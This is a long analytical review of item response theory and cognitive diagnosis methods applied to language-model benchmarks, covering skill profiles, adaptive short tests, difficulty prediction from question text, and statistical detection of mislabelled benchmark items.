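| 30 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

The third row is closest to the real data. There the method recovers 98% of the individual skills, but about four profiles in ten contain at least one error. The real case is probably harder, because the simulated errors in the starting matrix were random, whereas the real matrix systematically left out second and third skills. Real answers also may not follow the DINA model.

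### What "mastery" means in the Columbia study

Models' average mastery over the 28 skills has a rank correlation of 0.96 with their plain accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the estimates, and a much lower correlation would have been worrying. But the average could be right even if the estimates for individual skills were wrong.

The paper also reports an average "slipping parameter" of 0.53, but it is unclear whether this is a probability of failure or of success. The paper defines c as the probability that a model with all the required skills succeeds, which makes the slip 1 − c, but it also gives 0.53 as the average of c and calls it the slip. The figure is probably the probability of failure, because the same parameter has a correlation of −0.88 with the share of models that solved the item, and a success probability should rise with that share. Models with all the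 required skills would then succeed 47% of the time on average, rather than 53%.

In this fit, "mastery" means belonging to the better of two groups of models, which solves a typical problem about 50% of the time, compared with 15% for the other group. A teacher wouldn't say that a pupil who gets half the fraction problems wrong has mastered fractions. The correlation of −0.88 also suggests that the slip mostly measures difficulty, since DINA has no other way to represent one problem being much harder than another that needs the same skill.

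Average mastery is hard to compare across skills. It was 0.50 for "common divisors or multiples" and 0.31 for "congruence and modular", a neighbouring topic in number theory. Models may be weaker at the second, or its problems may separate stronger from weaker models at a higher level of ability. Comparing model families is safer because the skills stay the same. Qwen models averaged roughly 0.55 to 0.75 on nearly every skill, while DeepSeek models ranged from 0.58 on common divisors to 0.20 on vector operations. Surprisingly, Llama 2 models scored higher than the newer Llama 3 models, but their plain accuracy was also higher (28.5% against 12% to 16%). The 5% cut-off may have removed most of the ordinary Llama 2 models and left an unusual group.

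### One hundred skills across five benchmarks

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, covering 3,811 models and 9,523 items from MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as word limits. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question required, which produced 13,276 different descriptions. The researchers grouped these by similarity into 100 skills, about 1.5 per item. They then fitted a neural CDM, which scores each model from 0 to 1 on each skill. A small network estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from its text, so the method, unlike an ordinary 2PL, can make predictions for new items.

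For 780 pairs of a question and an assigned skill, three engineering graduates judged whether answering the question required the skill. A majority of the three accepted 652 pairs (83.6%), and their agreement was good (0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance). This check can reveal unnecessary skills but not missing ones. It also included no deliberately mismatched pairs, so it does not show how often these annotators would accept a wrong label.

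Retraining the fitted model with different random starting values gave nearly the same profiles. For a typical skill, the grades from two runs had a correlation of 0.96 across models. For IRTNet, a neural item response model with hundreds of unnamed abilities, the correlation was about 0. Most of this difference between runs was expected, since nothing fixes the direction of IRTNet's axes. But rotating one run to match the other as closely as possible raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43.

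Much of SkillEval's stability comes from using the same Q-matrix in every run. A fixed matrix ties each number to the same items, whether or not the skill names are right. A useful profile must be stable, but a matrix full of mistakes might also produce stable profiles. A stricter test of stability would repeat the whole process, including GPT-4o-mini's labelling. When the researchers ran the labelling twice on MATH and GPQA, the words in the two sets of labels overlapped by 73%.

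They also compared predictions using AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Method | AUC on known items | AUC on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL, one ability | 86.2% | Not possible |
| IRTNet, 232 to 1,024 abilities | 81.4% to 81.7% | 75.0% to 75.4% |
| SkillEval, 100 skills | 81.7% | 72.2% |

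On known items, the 2PL with its single ability beat SkillEval with its 100 skills by 4.5 points. The 2PL has an advantage because it has a separate difficulty and discrimination for every item, while SkillEval has to infer them from the item's text. The study doesn't include a version of SkillEval with a single ability and the same text-based item parameters, which would be needed to find out what the skills contribute.

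SkillEval did better at estimating overall scores. Its predicted scores on unseen MATH items correlated at 0.98 with the real scores, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet. On IFEval, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.72, respectively. Arda and colleagues reasonably argue that comparing models matters more in an evaluation than predicting single answers.

### Skill tables written by experts

*From Scores to Skills* presents FinCDM, a set of skill profiles for 30 models in finance. The researchers built its skill table by dividing the outline of the Chinese examination for certified public accountants into 70 concepts, such as leases and deferred tax. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor wrote three questions for each concept and checked one another's labels. Their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each model answered every question ten times.

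The number of concepts a model has mastered often doesn't match its accuracy. GLM-4 mastered the most concepts, 40 of 70, with an accuracy of 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mastered 33 with an accuracy of 84%. If each question counts towards one concept, Gemini 2.5 Pro must have correctly answered at least 70% of the questions on the concepts it had supposedly not mastered.

The method may explain some of this. It uses three tables: E describes the questions, U the models and V the concepts. The product E × U approximates the response table, and E × V approximates the skill table. A model's mastery of a concept is the product of the model's entries in U and the concept's entries in V, and the researchers count the concept as mastered above 0.9. But halving every number in E and doubling every number in U and V leaves both approximations unchanged and quadruples every mastery value. Only a penalty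 on large numbers, whose strength the analyst chooses, fixes the scale, so the 0.9 cut-off isn't a 90% probability.

FinCDM correctly reproduced 93.8% of the answers, against 71.4% and 74.7% for two neural CDMs. These are the same answers used to fit the models, so the figures mostly measure how flexible each model is. A useful comparison would need answers held out from fitting.

In *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on 2,809 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese question bank. The bank was unpublished, so the models were less likely to have seen the questions before. Experts made the Q-matrix by hand, labelling the questions with 22 medical areas. All 41 models mastered the same 15 areas, including cardiology, and none mastered liver disorders or the area covering electrocardiograms, hypertension and lipids.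 The number of areas a model mastered correlated with its total score at 0.69.

Zheng and colleagues present these results as a warning against using the models in a liver department, but their scoring rule suggests another explanation. The method has no slip or guess parameters and gives each model the profile whose ideal answers are closest to the model's real ones. Nearly every question has only one label (2,856 labels for 2,809 questions), and for such a question the ideal answer is right if the model has mastered the area and wrong if it hasn't. A model is therefore counted as having mastered an area if it gets more than half of the area's questions right, after weighting. This is a low threshold, and a model with only half a billion parameters met it in cardiology.

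The weight of a question is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of models that solved it. It is 4 for a question that 20 of the 41 models solved and 42 for one that 40 solved. If all or none solved it, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers substituted 0.0001, which makes the weight about 10,000. Liver disorders has 15 questions. If every model failed one of them, which could happen if its answer key were wrong, that question would outweigh the other 14 and all 41 models would be classified as non-masters, unless a question that every model solved cancelled it. Questions that every model solved would have the opposite effect and could explain why so many areas have 100% mastery.

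That leaves five areas where the models differ. These areas have 85 questions in total, including three each in neuroscience and radiology. Zheng and colleagues point to three models with similar total scores and different profiles, but a difference in profile can depend on one or two answers.

### Profiles and accuracy by topic

SkillEval includes the most direct test of what profiles add. For 41 skills with at least ten held-out items, Arda and colleagues tested whether, among models equally accurate on the training items, those with a higher grade in a skill were also more accurate on held-out items that need it. They repeated the test with increasingly fine measures of accuracy, and ran a placebo in which they shuffled the skill labels of the held-out items within each benchmark.

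| Accuracy held constant | Correlation, real labels | Correlation, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| On each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| On each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The skill profile has some information that overall accuracy and benchmark scores lack, though it adds almost nothing once the analyst knows a model's accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks. Accuracy on ten or so items is noisy, which lowers all of these correlations, but the noise was the same in every row.

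Arda and colleagues found a similar result when they held out 200 models and predicted which new items each would solve. The AUC within a typical model was 0.68 when they gave every model the same average profile, and 0.69 when they estimated each model's own profile from 7,618 answers. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from knowing which items are hard for everyone, and very little from knowing a model's particular strengths.

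The researchers also used the profiles for routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Choosing the model with the highest predicted chance of success gave 65.7% right answers on 1,905 new items, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model overall. That is about 78 more right answers, 44 of them on MATH, where the strongest model was weak. Picking the best model for each benchmark might have achieved much of the gain, but the researchers didn't test that. A simpler method, which used no named skills, chose the model that had done best on the ten most similar training questions and got 62.1% right.

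Profiles have a clearer advantage when there are few answers. With 100 randomly chosen answers from a new model, SkillEval's predictions of the five benchmark scores were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 10.7 for counting right answers. With 500 answers, the errors were 4.9 and 5.2 points. The fitted model captures which skills tend to occur together, so an answer on one topic also helps estimate skill on others.

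The expert-built studies have no such test, but their examples suggest a similar conclusion. The FinCDM paper checks its method on two concepts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not mastered. The model had answered all six questions on them incorrectly, which a simple count of its wrong answers would also have shown.

Skill profiles add to topic scores mainly when items require several skills at once. SkillEval gives the example of a BBH puzzle about people trading books, which requires following a sequence of events and tracking the traded objects. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 22% or 33% of the time, depending on which one, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. When each item has only one skill label, as nearly all items in the medical study do, there are no skill combinations to compare, and the profile is a topic score divided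 into two levels.

Skill tables are useful even without fitted profiles, because they show which skills a benchmark tests. FinCDM labelled 101 accounting questions from an existing benchmark and found that they covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, with commercial law appearing 13 times. In SkillEval's table, MATH and IFEval together cover 87 of the 100 skills. Adding GPQA raises the total to 98, and adding BBH's 5,761 items raises it only to 99.

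### Evidence that a skill is real

If a named skill is an ability that helps a model on every item that needs it, learning about the skill from one benchmark should help to predict answers on another. Arda and colleagues tested this by training SkillEval on MATH, BBH and GPQA and testing it on MuSR and IFEval. The AUC on the new items was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On IFEval, choosing models by their skills gave 41% correct answers, compared with 44% from choosing at random. Some IFEval skills never occurred in the training items, but 77% of the IFEval items involved only skills that did.

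Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested whether language models that solve a question also solve its prerequisites, such as addition for multiplication. They used New York State's teaching standards to identify prerequisites among 4,118 school mathematics questions, and compared eight models with over 18,000 students. For 73% of the questions that students solved, they had also solved every prerequisite. For the best model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the figure was 48%, although it solved 92.5% of all questions and the students solved 79.6%.

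Solving every prerequisite is a demanding standard, since a question has 16 on average. A model that solved a random 92.5% of questions would solve all 16 only 29% of the time. If the researchers counted only the questions that each student had attempted, the students also had fewer prerequisites to get right. The average share of prerequisites solved is a fairer measure, and the gap is smaller on this measure but still large. Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy of 77.1% is close to the students', solved 82.8% of the prerequisites of questions it got right, while the students solved 93.6%. Part of this gap may come from pooling students of different abilities, because the strongest students tend to solve both the advanced questions and their prerequisites.

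Cui and colleagues also gave three Qwen models worked examples of prerequisite questions before the target question. Accuracy changed by −0.6, +0.7 and +0.5 percentage points. These changes are within chance for about 1,400 questions, so the experiment can't show whether prerequisites help a little or not at all. Examples that resembled the target question helped more.

Another approach is to disable a skill in the model and measure how much its benchmark accuracy drops. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) defined ten abilities, from deductive reasoning to recall of facts, and had a language model write 2,000 questions for each. For each ability, they found the 1.024% of weights in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for its questions, set them to zero and retested the model on ten benchmarks. The score for each benchmark is the drop in accuracy divided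 by the model's original lead over chance. If accuracy on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 20/55, or 0.36.

Every benchmark depended on several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, depended most on recalling facts and understanding relations between things in a passage, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. Either GSM8K isn't mainly a test of arithmetic for this model, or the deleted weights supported more than one ability. The method can't easily distinguish these explanations, because weights that matter for one ability's questions may also matter for reading any question.

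Training can improve some skills without significantly changing most others. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests. Fourteen of the 100 skills differed significantly, and most of the 11 that rose concerned following instructions, as one would hope. Accuracy on IFEval would also have shown this improvement. Arda and colleagues say that showing that one skill depends on another would require training on one skill at a time, which the developers didn't do.

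In a good experiment, researchers would write down their predictions in advance. For example, suppose a model that can neither add nor multiply takes the arithmetic test with 2 + 3, 5 × 2 and (2 + 3) × 2. With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, DINA predicts that the model has a 0.2 probability of answering each item correctly.

| Training | 2 + 3 | 5 × 2 | (2 + 3) × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
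| Addition only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Multiplication only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last column is the most informative, because a topic score doesn't predict that an item will stay hard after training on one skill and become easy after training on both. The training material would have to come from a different source than the test items, or exposure could produce the same gains. A control group of models should receive the same amount of training on an unrelated skill, since any extra training in mathematics may slightly improve performance on all items.

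The benchmarks are big enough to test a skill label by training a model on that skill. The Columbia study has about 32 problems per skill. If training moved a model from the weaker group to the stronger one, its right answers on those problems should rise from about 5 to about 15, roughly three times the difference that chance would typically produce. If the model improved just as much on problems that don't list the skill, the label would be wrong, even if the original profile fitted the answers well.

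## What have fitted models been shown to predict and detect?

SkillEval's clearest advantage over counting right answers came when a new model had answered only 100 questions. Shortening tests is also the best-established practical use of item response models, and examinations such as the GRE have used them this way for years. Researchers also use fitted models to find faulty questions in AI benchmarks. Both uses have simpler alternatives. Researchers can build a short test from random questions and score it by the average, and they can find suspect questions by checking where the strongest models' answers differ from the answer key.

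### Choosing the next item

In a computerised adaptive test, the program chooses each item after seeing the answers so far:

1. Start with an ability estimate, usually the calibration group's average.
2. Give the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate.
3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

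Suppose the pool has Rasch items of every difficulty, and the prior for ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has difficulty 0. A right answer raises the estimate to 0.40, so the next item has difficulty 0.40. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.74. If the language model then misses an item of difficulty 0.74, the estimate falls to 0.45.

Choosing items to match a language model's ability reduces the number needed, and the reduction is larger when the ordinary test is a poor match. A Rasch item provides 0.25 units of information when its difficulty equals the model's ability and 0.105 when it is 2 logits too easy, so a test made of such easy items needs 2.4 times as many for the same precision. At 3 logits it needs 5.5 times as many. If most of a benchmark's items are already close to the model's ability, choosing among them gains little.

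Under the 2PL, the adaptive testing program also favours items with high estimated discriminations. The calibration overestimated some of these by chance, so the reported standard error will be too small. The item parameters must also hold for the new examinee. Stanford AIMS Lab treats adaptive testing as conditional on the Rasch model fitting the data.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea on real language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They studied pretraining, the long first stage of training, when developers measure a model repeatedly. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 models from a public leaderboard. They then scored between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six other models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters.

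The first measure is how far apart a model's ranks were on two benchmarks that test similar skills, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. The second is how much the training curve fluctuated. It adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls and divides by the net change, so a curve that only rises scores about 1. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, 2PL | Adaptive items, 2PL |
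|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain in rank distance comes from scoring with the 2PL, because it adjusts for a random sample that happens to be easy or hard. Most of the gain in steadiness comes from choosing the items. With 500 items, the three methods differ by less than one place in rank, but the adaptive test still fluctuates half as much.

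Hofmann and colleagues also report that 500 adaptive items beat accuracy on the full benchmarks. The difference is small in rank distance (8.3 against 9.1) but suspiciously large in fluctuation (4.9 against 23.8). Accuracy on a full benchmark should fluctuate less than accuracy on 500 random items, which scored 10.2. The likely cause is that the fluctuation measure divides by net change, so it can be enormous for a model that ends training close to where it started. The comparisons in the table are safer because they use equal numbers of items.

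Adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled questions. Using the MMLU questions that other researchers had identified as mislabelled, Hofmann and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 in a random test of 100 items and 0.01 in an adaptive one. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discriminations and provide little information, so adaptive tests rarely select them. An adaptive test can also stop when the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, that took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

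The method works less well for a model stronger than any in the calibration. Items that every calibration model failed all get the same maximum difficulty, so the program soon reaches them and cannot rank them by difficulty. Analysts have to refit the item parameters as stronger models appear. The experiment also suits adaptive testing unusually well, because a model's ability changes enormously during pretraining. Adaptive testing has less room to improve results when the comparison is between two finished models of similar strength.

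### Fixed short tests and random items

Earlier methods gave every model the same short test. The best known, tinyBenchmarks (2024), fits an item response model to existing results, groups items with similar parameters and keeps the item closest to the middle of each group. In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison, its 100 items gave a rank distance of 9.8, much better than the 16.9 for random items, but its curves fluctuated more (30.5 against 19.8 for random items).

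*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often a short test puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. It used the results of up to 470 models and averaged over 50 random splits of models and items. On MMLU-Pro, when two models were 2 points apart on the full benchmark, no method with 10 items ordered them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random sampling, passed 90%.

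Among very short tests, tinyBenchmarks came second to Anchor Points, which groups items by the models' confidence and uses no item response model. By about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with both. In 51% of comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters, a 25-item test would give the right order less than 80% of the time.

SkillEval's lead over plain counting also nearly disappeared by 500 answers. Fixed short tests are therefore good for sorting models roughly, but measuring the small differences between competing models takes hundreds of items, and at that length random items do nearly as well without calibration. Yauney and colleagues didn't test adaptive selection, which may still give somewhat steadier results.

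### Estimating difficulty from the text

Adaptive testing requires a difficulty for every item, but a new question has no answers to estimate it from. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used data from 172 models and 22 benchmarks to train a system to predict difficulty from a question's text, a method they call amortised calibration. The open model Llama-3-8B converted each question, along with a line describing its benchmark, into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula used these to predict a Rasch difficulty. The resulting fits and ability estimates closely matched those from ordinary calibration, including on questions left out of the training.

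The researchers scored a model on 50 random questions and used the score to predict its answers to 50 others. Rasch scores gave an AUC of 0.78, and plain averages gave 0.50, the same as guessing. But an average gives the same prediction for every question, so it can't do better than 0.50 on this measure. The researchers' baselines also showed that most of the predictive power came from knowing which questions are hard rather than from the models' abilities.

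In another experiment, the researchers drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions from each benchmark and scored a model not used in the calibration. Its average scores formed one cluster for the easy subsets and another for the hard ones. Neither cluster included the model's score on the full benchmark, but the Rasch estimates did. Adjusting for difficulty is therefore well worth doing when models have answered different questions.

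In their 2026 roadmap, Truong and colleagues credit this work with recovering benchmark accuracy to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the items. The 2025 paper instead reports a simulation of 200 examinees that counted the items needed to reach 95% reliability, meaning that error makes up 5% of the variation in the estimated abilities. Adaptive tests needed 53% fewer items than random ones on average, and up to 86% fewer. These reductions are probably optimistic, because the simulated examinees followed the Rasch model exactly and real ones don't.

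On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with about 5,000 items, 31 adaptive items reportedly reached 95% reliability. The roadmap calls this a 99.4% cut in cost, but that figure compares the adaptive test with the whole benchmark, and a random test wouldn't need all 5,000 items either. The 31-item result is also hard to reconcile with the Rasch formulas. Even 31 perfectly matched Rasch items provide only 7.75 units of information, which gives an error variance of 0.13. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as in the simulation, reliability can be at most about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 takes at least 76 items. The saving relative to random items may still be about right, because the same criterion was used for both kinds of test.

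The predictor also supplied the training signal for a language model that writes questions of a requested difficulty. The generated questions missed their target by 0.15 logits on average, but the same predictor measured that error, so it is weak evidence of their true difficulty. A better check used real answers to generated AIR-Bench questions. For eight models outside the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those from the original ones, though an estimate from eight models is imprecise.

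The researchers also scored four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench. The March 2023 version had an ability of 0.79, the June version 0.99, the November version 0.02 and the version numbered 0125 −0.63. They mistakenly dated the last one to January 2023 and concluded that safety had improved before it declined. OpenAI released it in January 2024, so the scores fell steadily after June 2023. Plain accuracy would also show this fall if all four versions answered the same questions, because the Rasch ability then depends only on the total score.

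### How a wrong answer key shows up

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is B, but the answer key lists C. Weak models guess among the options, and strong models mostly work out that the answer is B.

| | Chose B (right) | Chose C (the key) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weak models | 5 | 5 |
| 20 strong models | 18 | 1 |

The weak models score 25% on this question and the strong ones 5%. If the models within each group have equal totals on the rest of the test, the item-total correlation (the correlation between success on this question and the total score) is −0.28. A 2PL model that allows negative discriminations would estimate a negative one for this question.

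When the answer key is right and the test measures one ability, the item-total correlation should be positive. Success on any item and the total score both tend to rise with ability, so they can't be negatively correlated across models. Truong and colleagues derive this result from the Rasch model in their study of faulty questions, which also proves that the Rasch model must hold if the total score is sufficient for ability.

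A negative correlation can have other causes. If a test measures two abilities that conflict, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look dangerous, sound items can correlate negatively. Chance also produces some negative values. With 90 models, an item whose true correlation is 0.2 has about a 2.5% chance of showing a negative one, so a benchmark of 1,000 such items would produce about 25 false alarms. With 40 models, the chance is about 10%. Reviewers can therefore use the statistic to decide which questions to check first, but they still have to check them.

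### Faulty questions in nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues tested three such statistics on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used 997 questions, 88 of which an earlier human revision had marked as faulty. (Their introduction puts the share at about 5%, but 88 of 997 is 8.8%.) All three statistics found the marked questions sooner than two simpler measures based on how much the models disagreed with one another. None found them all, and each flagged some that the others missed.

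They then chose the statistic based on an item's average correlation with all the other items and applied it to nine benchmarks. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Two doctors checked the medical ones, and a native speaker checked the Thai ones. In the best case, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty.

The faults were of several kinds:

- **Wrong keys.** A GSM8K question about four girls raising money has the answer 2,280 in the key, but the amounts add up to 2,180.
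- **Grading errors.** A question gives prices such as "$0.25" and the right total is 7 dollars, but the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".
- **Ambiguous wording.** A slang-filled AIR-Bench request asks for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better.

The 84% figure lacks a baseline for most of the benchmarks, because the experts reviewed only flagged questions and nobody knows what share of randomly chosen ones they would have rejected. For GSM8K, people inspected the first 100 questions, which no statistic had selected, and found about 30 faulty ones, 28 of them because of the grader. This suggests that random checking would also find many faults there, as long as grading errors count.

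On those 100 questions, the researchers also asked OpenAI's o1 to judge each question from its text, its key and several models' answers. They report 98% precision, which can't be right for about 30 faulty questions, because a single false alarm would lower it to 97%. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly. Either way, having a strong language model read every question is a serious alternative to the statistics. The statistics take almost no compute if the answers already exist, so they are most useful for deciding which questions the language model or the experts should read first.

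Precision rose with the number of models and of organisations that had built them. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but two of their own benchmarks had only about 40 models.

### An impossible score

Truong and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate how faulty questions can affect a model's ranking. It ranked third lowest on GSM8K before the revision and second highest afterwards. The paper gives only these ranks.

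The 2026 roadmap by Truong and colleagues gives percentages for the same claim, reporting that DeepSeek-R1 rose from 80.9% to 94.6% after 8.8% of the questions were removed. This is impossible, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed question, its score would have risen only to 88.7% (80.9/91.2). That score would put it seventh in the roadmap's ranking of 11 models.

Regrading could raise a score past 88.7%, because an answer such as "$7.00" would change from wrong to right while the question stayed in the test. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that the benchmark was "updated", which could include regrading, but the roadmap describes only removing questions. The change in rank is therefore a better figure to cite than the percentages.

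### An audit of seven benchmarks

In a later and larger audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which the model sees several responses to a request and must pick the one that the benchmark labels as best.

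Their method uses the upper limit d of the 4PL, which is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. They first estimated the models' abilities from the items on which stronger models tended to do better, then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item's curve twice. They set d to 1 in one fit, so that a strong enough model always agrees with the answer key, and to 0 in the other, so that agreement falls towards zero as ability rises. An item is suspect if the second curve fits better, and the difference in fit measures how suspect it is. The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted.

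GPT-5.4 checked the flags by labelling each item as correct, mislabelled or subjective after reading other models' arguments for and against the answer key. The next table gives the share of the 200 most suspicious items that were mislabelled, leaving out the subjective ones.

| Method | Mislabelled items in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two 4PL fits | 95.0% |
| Share of the ten strongest models that disagree with the key | 91.5% |
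| Lowest upper limit d in the 4PL | 87.0% |
| Share of all models that disagree with the key | 73.5% |
| Lowest discrimination in a plain 2PL | 72.5% |

In the simple list based on the ten strongest models, 183 of the top 200 items were mislabelled, against 190 for the 4PL comparison. The plain 2PL did much worse than the simple list, so using an item response model isn't enough in itself. The 4PL comparison's advantage also depends on the number of models. With all 114 models, 98% of its top 100 items were mislabelled, against 89% for the simple list. With 15 models, both methods scored about 85%, and with seven, the 4PL comparison did worse than the simple list, at 71% against 75%.

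GPT-5.4's labels are not an independent check, because the method flags items on which strong models reject the key, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model that is likely to share their mistakes. Land and Bikel refitted everything without GPT-5.4's own answers and got almost the same ranking, but this doesn't remove errors that strong models share. They also reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a key when "subjective" would have been a better label.

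GPQA Diamond shows how the method can go wrong. Because the questions need expert knowledge, Land and Bikel assumed that all the answer keys were right, but the method flagged six of the 165 items as mislabelled. Weak models answered these items almost at random while strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong option, which is the same response pattern that a wrong key produces. Some of the six may be mislabelled, but only a subject expert could tell.

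The flagged items made up less than 1% of the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, but 32% of the hardest chat items in RM-Bench, a preference benchmark. RM-Bench's developers inserted errors into one response in each pair and then changed the style of both, so a short correct response can lose to a longer, more helpful one with a small mistake. Other benchmarks had copied errors from older datasets. One preferred response about business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

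### The reward model that agreed with wrong labels

Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score other models' responses for use in training. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the benchmark's label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

Agreement with the key on mislabelled items is a better test for exposure than a high score. Ability and exposure both lead a model to agree with a correct key, but when the key is wrong, ability should lead it to disagree and exposure to agree. If the reward model had agreed with the key on every exposed item and behaved like its peers on the rest, it would have had to train on about 65% of the flagged items.

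The model agreed with flagged labels unusually often only on preference items, which fits three explanations. Some of the benchmarks' items could have been included by accident in its training data, about 40 million preference pairs from public sources. The developers could also have selected training data or model versions that did well on public benchmarks, which would favour the benchmarks' quirks even if the model never trained on their items. Or the model may reward the same features of a response, such as brevity, as the rule that produced the wrong labels. The developers released the training data of an earlier generation of their reward models but not of this one, so outsiders can't search this model's data for the flagged items.

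### Does a useful fit measure ability?

An ability estimate can accurately predict a language model's scores even if the model lacks that ability. Suppose model A has memorised the answers to 60% of a benchmark and fails everything else, while model B can solve 60% of such questions by reasoning. An analyst who estimates both abilities from half the items will predict about 60% on the other half, and both predictions will be right because A's memorised answers are spread over both halves. Held-out items from the same benchmark therefore can't distinguish A from B. On newly written questions of the same kind, B would still score about 60% and A would score almost nothing.

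In their work on amortised calibration, Truong and colleagues used data on 67 models to predict models' abilities from the computing power used to train them. For models and questions left out of the fitting, this gave an AUC of 0.82. They suggest that "ability" may measure how closely a model matches the internet text it trained on, and that a difficult question may be one unlike that text. They haven't tested this. Even if they are right, the Rasch model would predict answers just as well, and adaptive tests would save just as many items.

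A fit that predicts well on average can still be wrong about a particular skill. The language model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during pretraining, as measured by TruthfulQA. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability to all six benchmarks together, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA items rose, because the fit emphasised the items that follow the general trend. They therefore fitted each benchmark separately. BenchMIRT predicted hidden answers better than benchmark averages did but ranked models slightly less accurately.

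Finding faulty questions requires even less. It works if most items rank the models similarly, whatever makes the top models strong. But if the strongest models have memorised a wrong key, their answers will match it and the question will look sound. Deleting every flagged question without review would also remove questions like those in GPQA on which strong models share a mistake. These deletions would inflate the scores of the same models whose answers caused the questions to be flagged.

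The rank comparisons in Fluid Benchmarking are better evidence of ability than tests on held-out items, because memorising one benchmark's answers wouldn't help a model on another. But both benchmarks in each pair are public, so a model could have trained on both. Amortised calibration makes a harder test possible. An evaluator could write questions after a model's training ends, predict their difficulties from the text before any model answers them, and check whether the ability estimated on the old questions predicts success on the new ones. The experiment with generated AIR-Bench questions comes closest, but they came from a generator trained to imitate the old ones.
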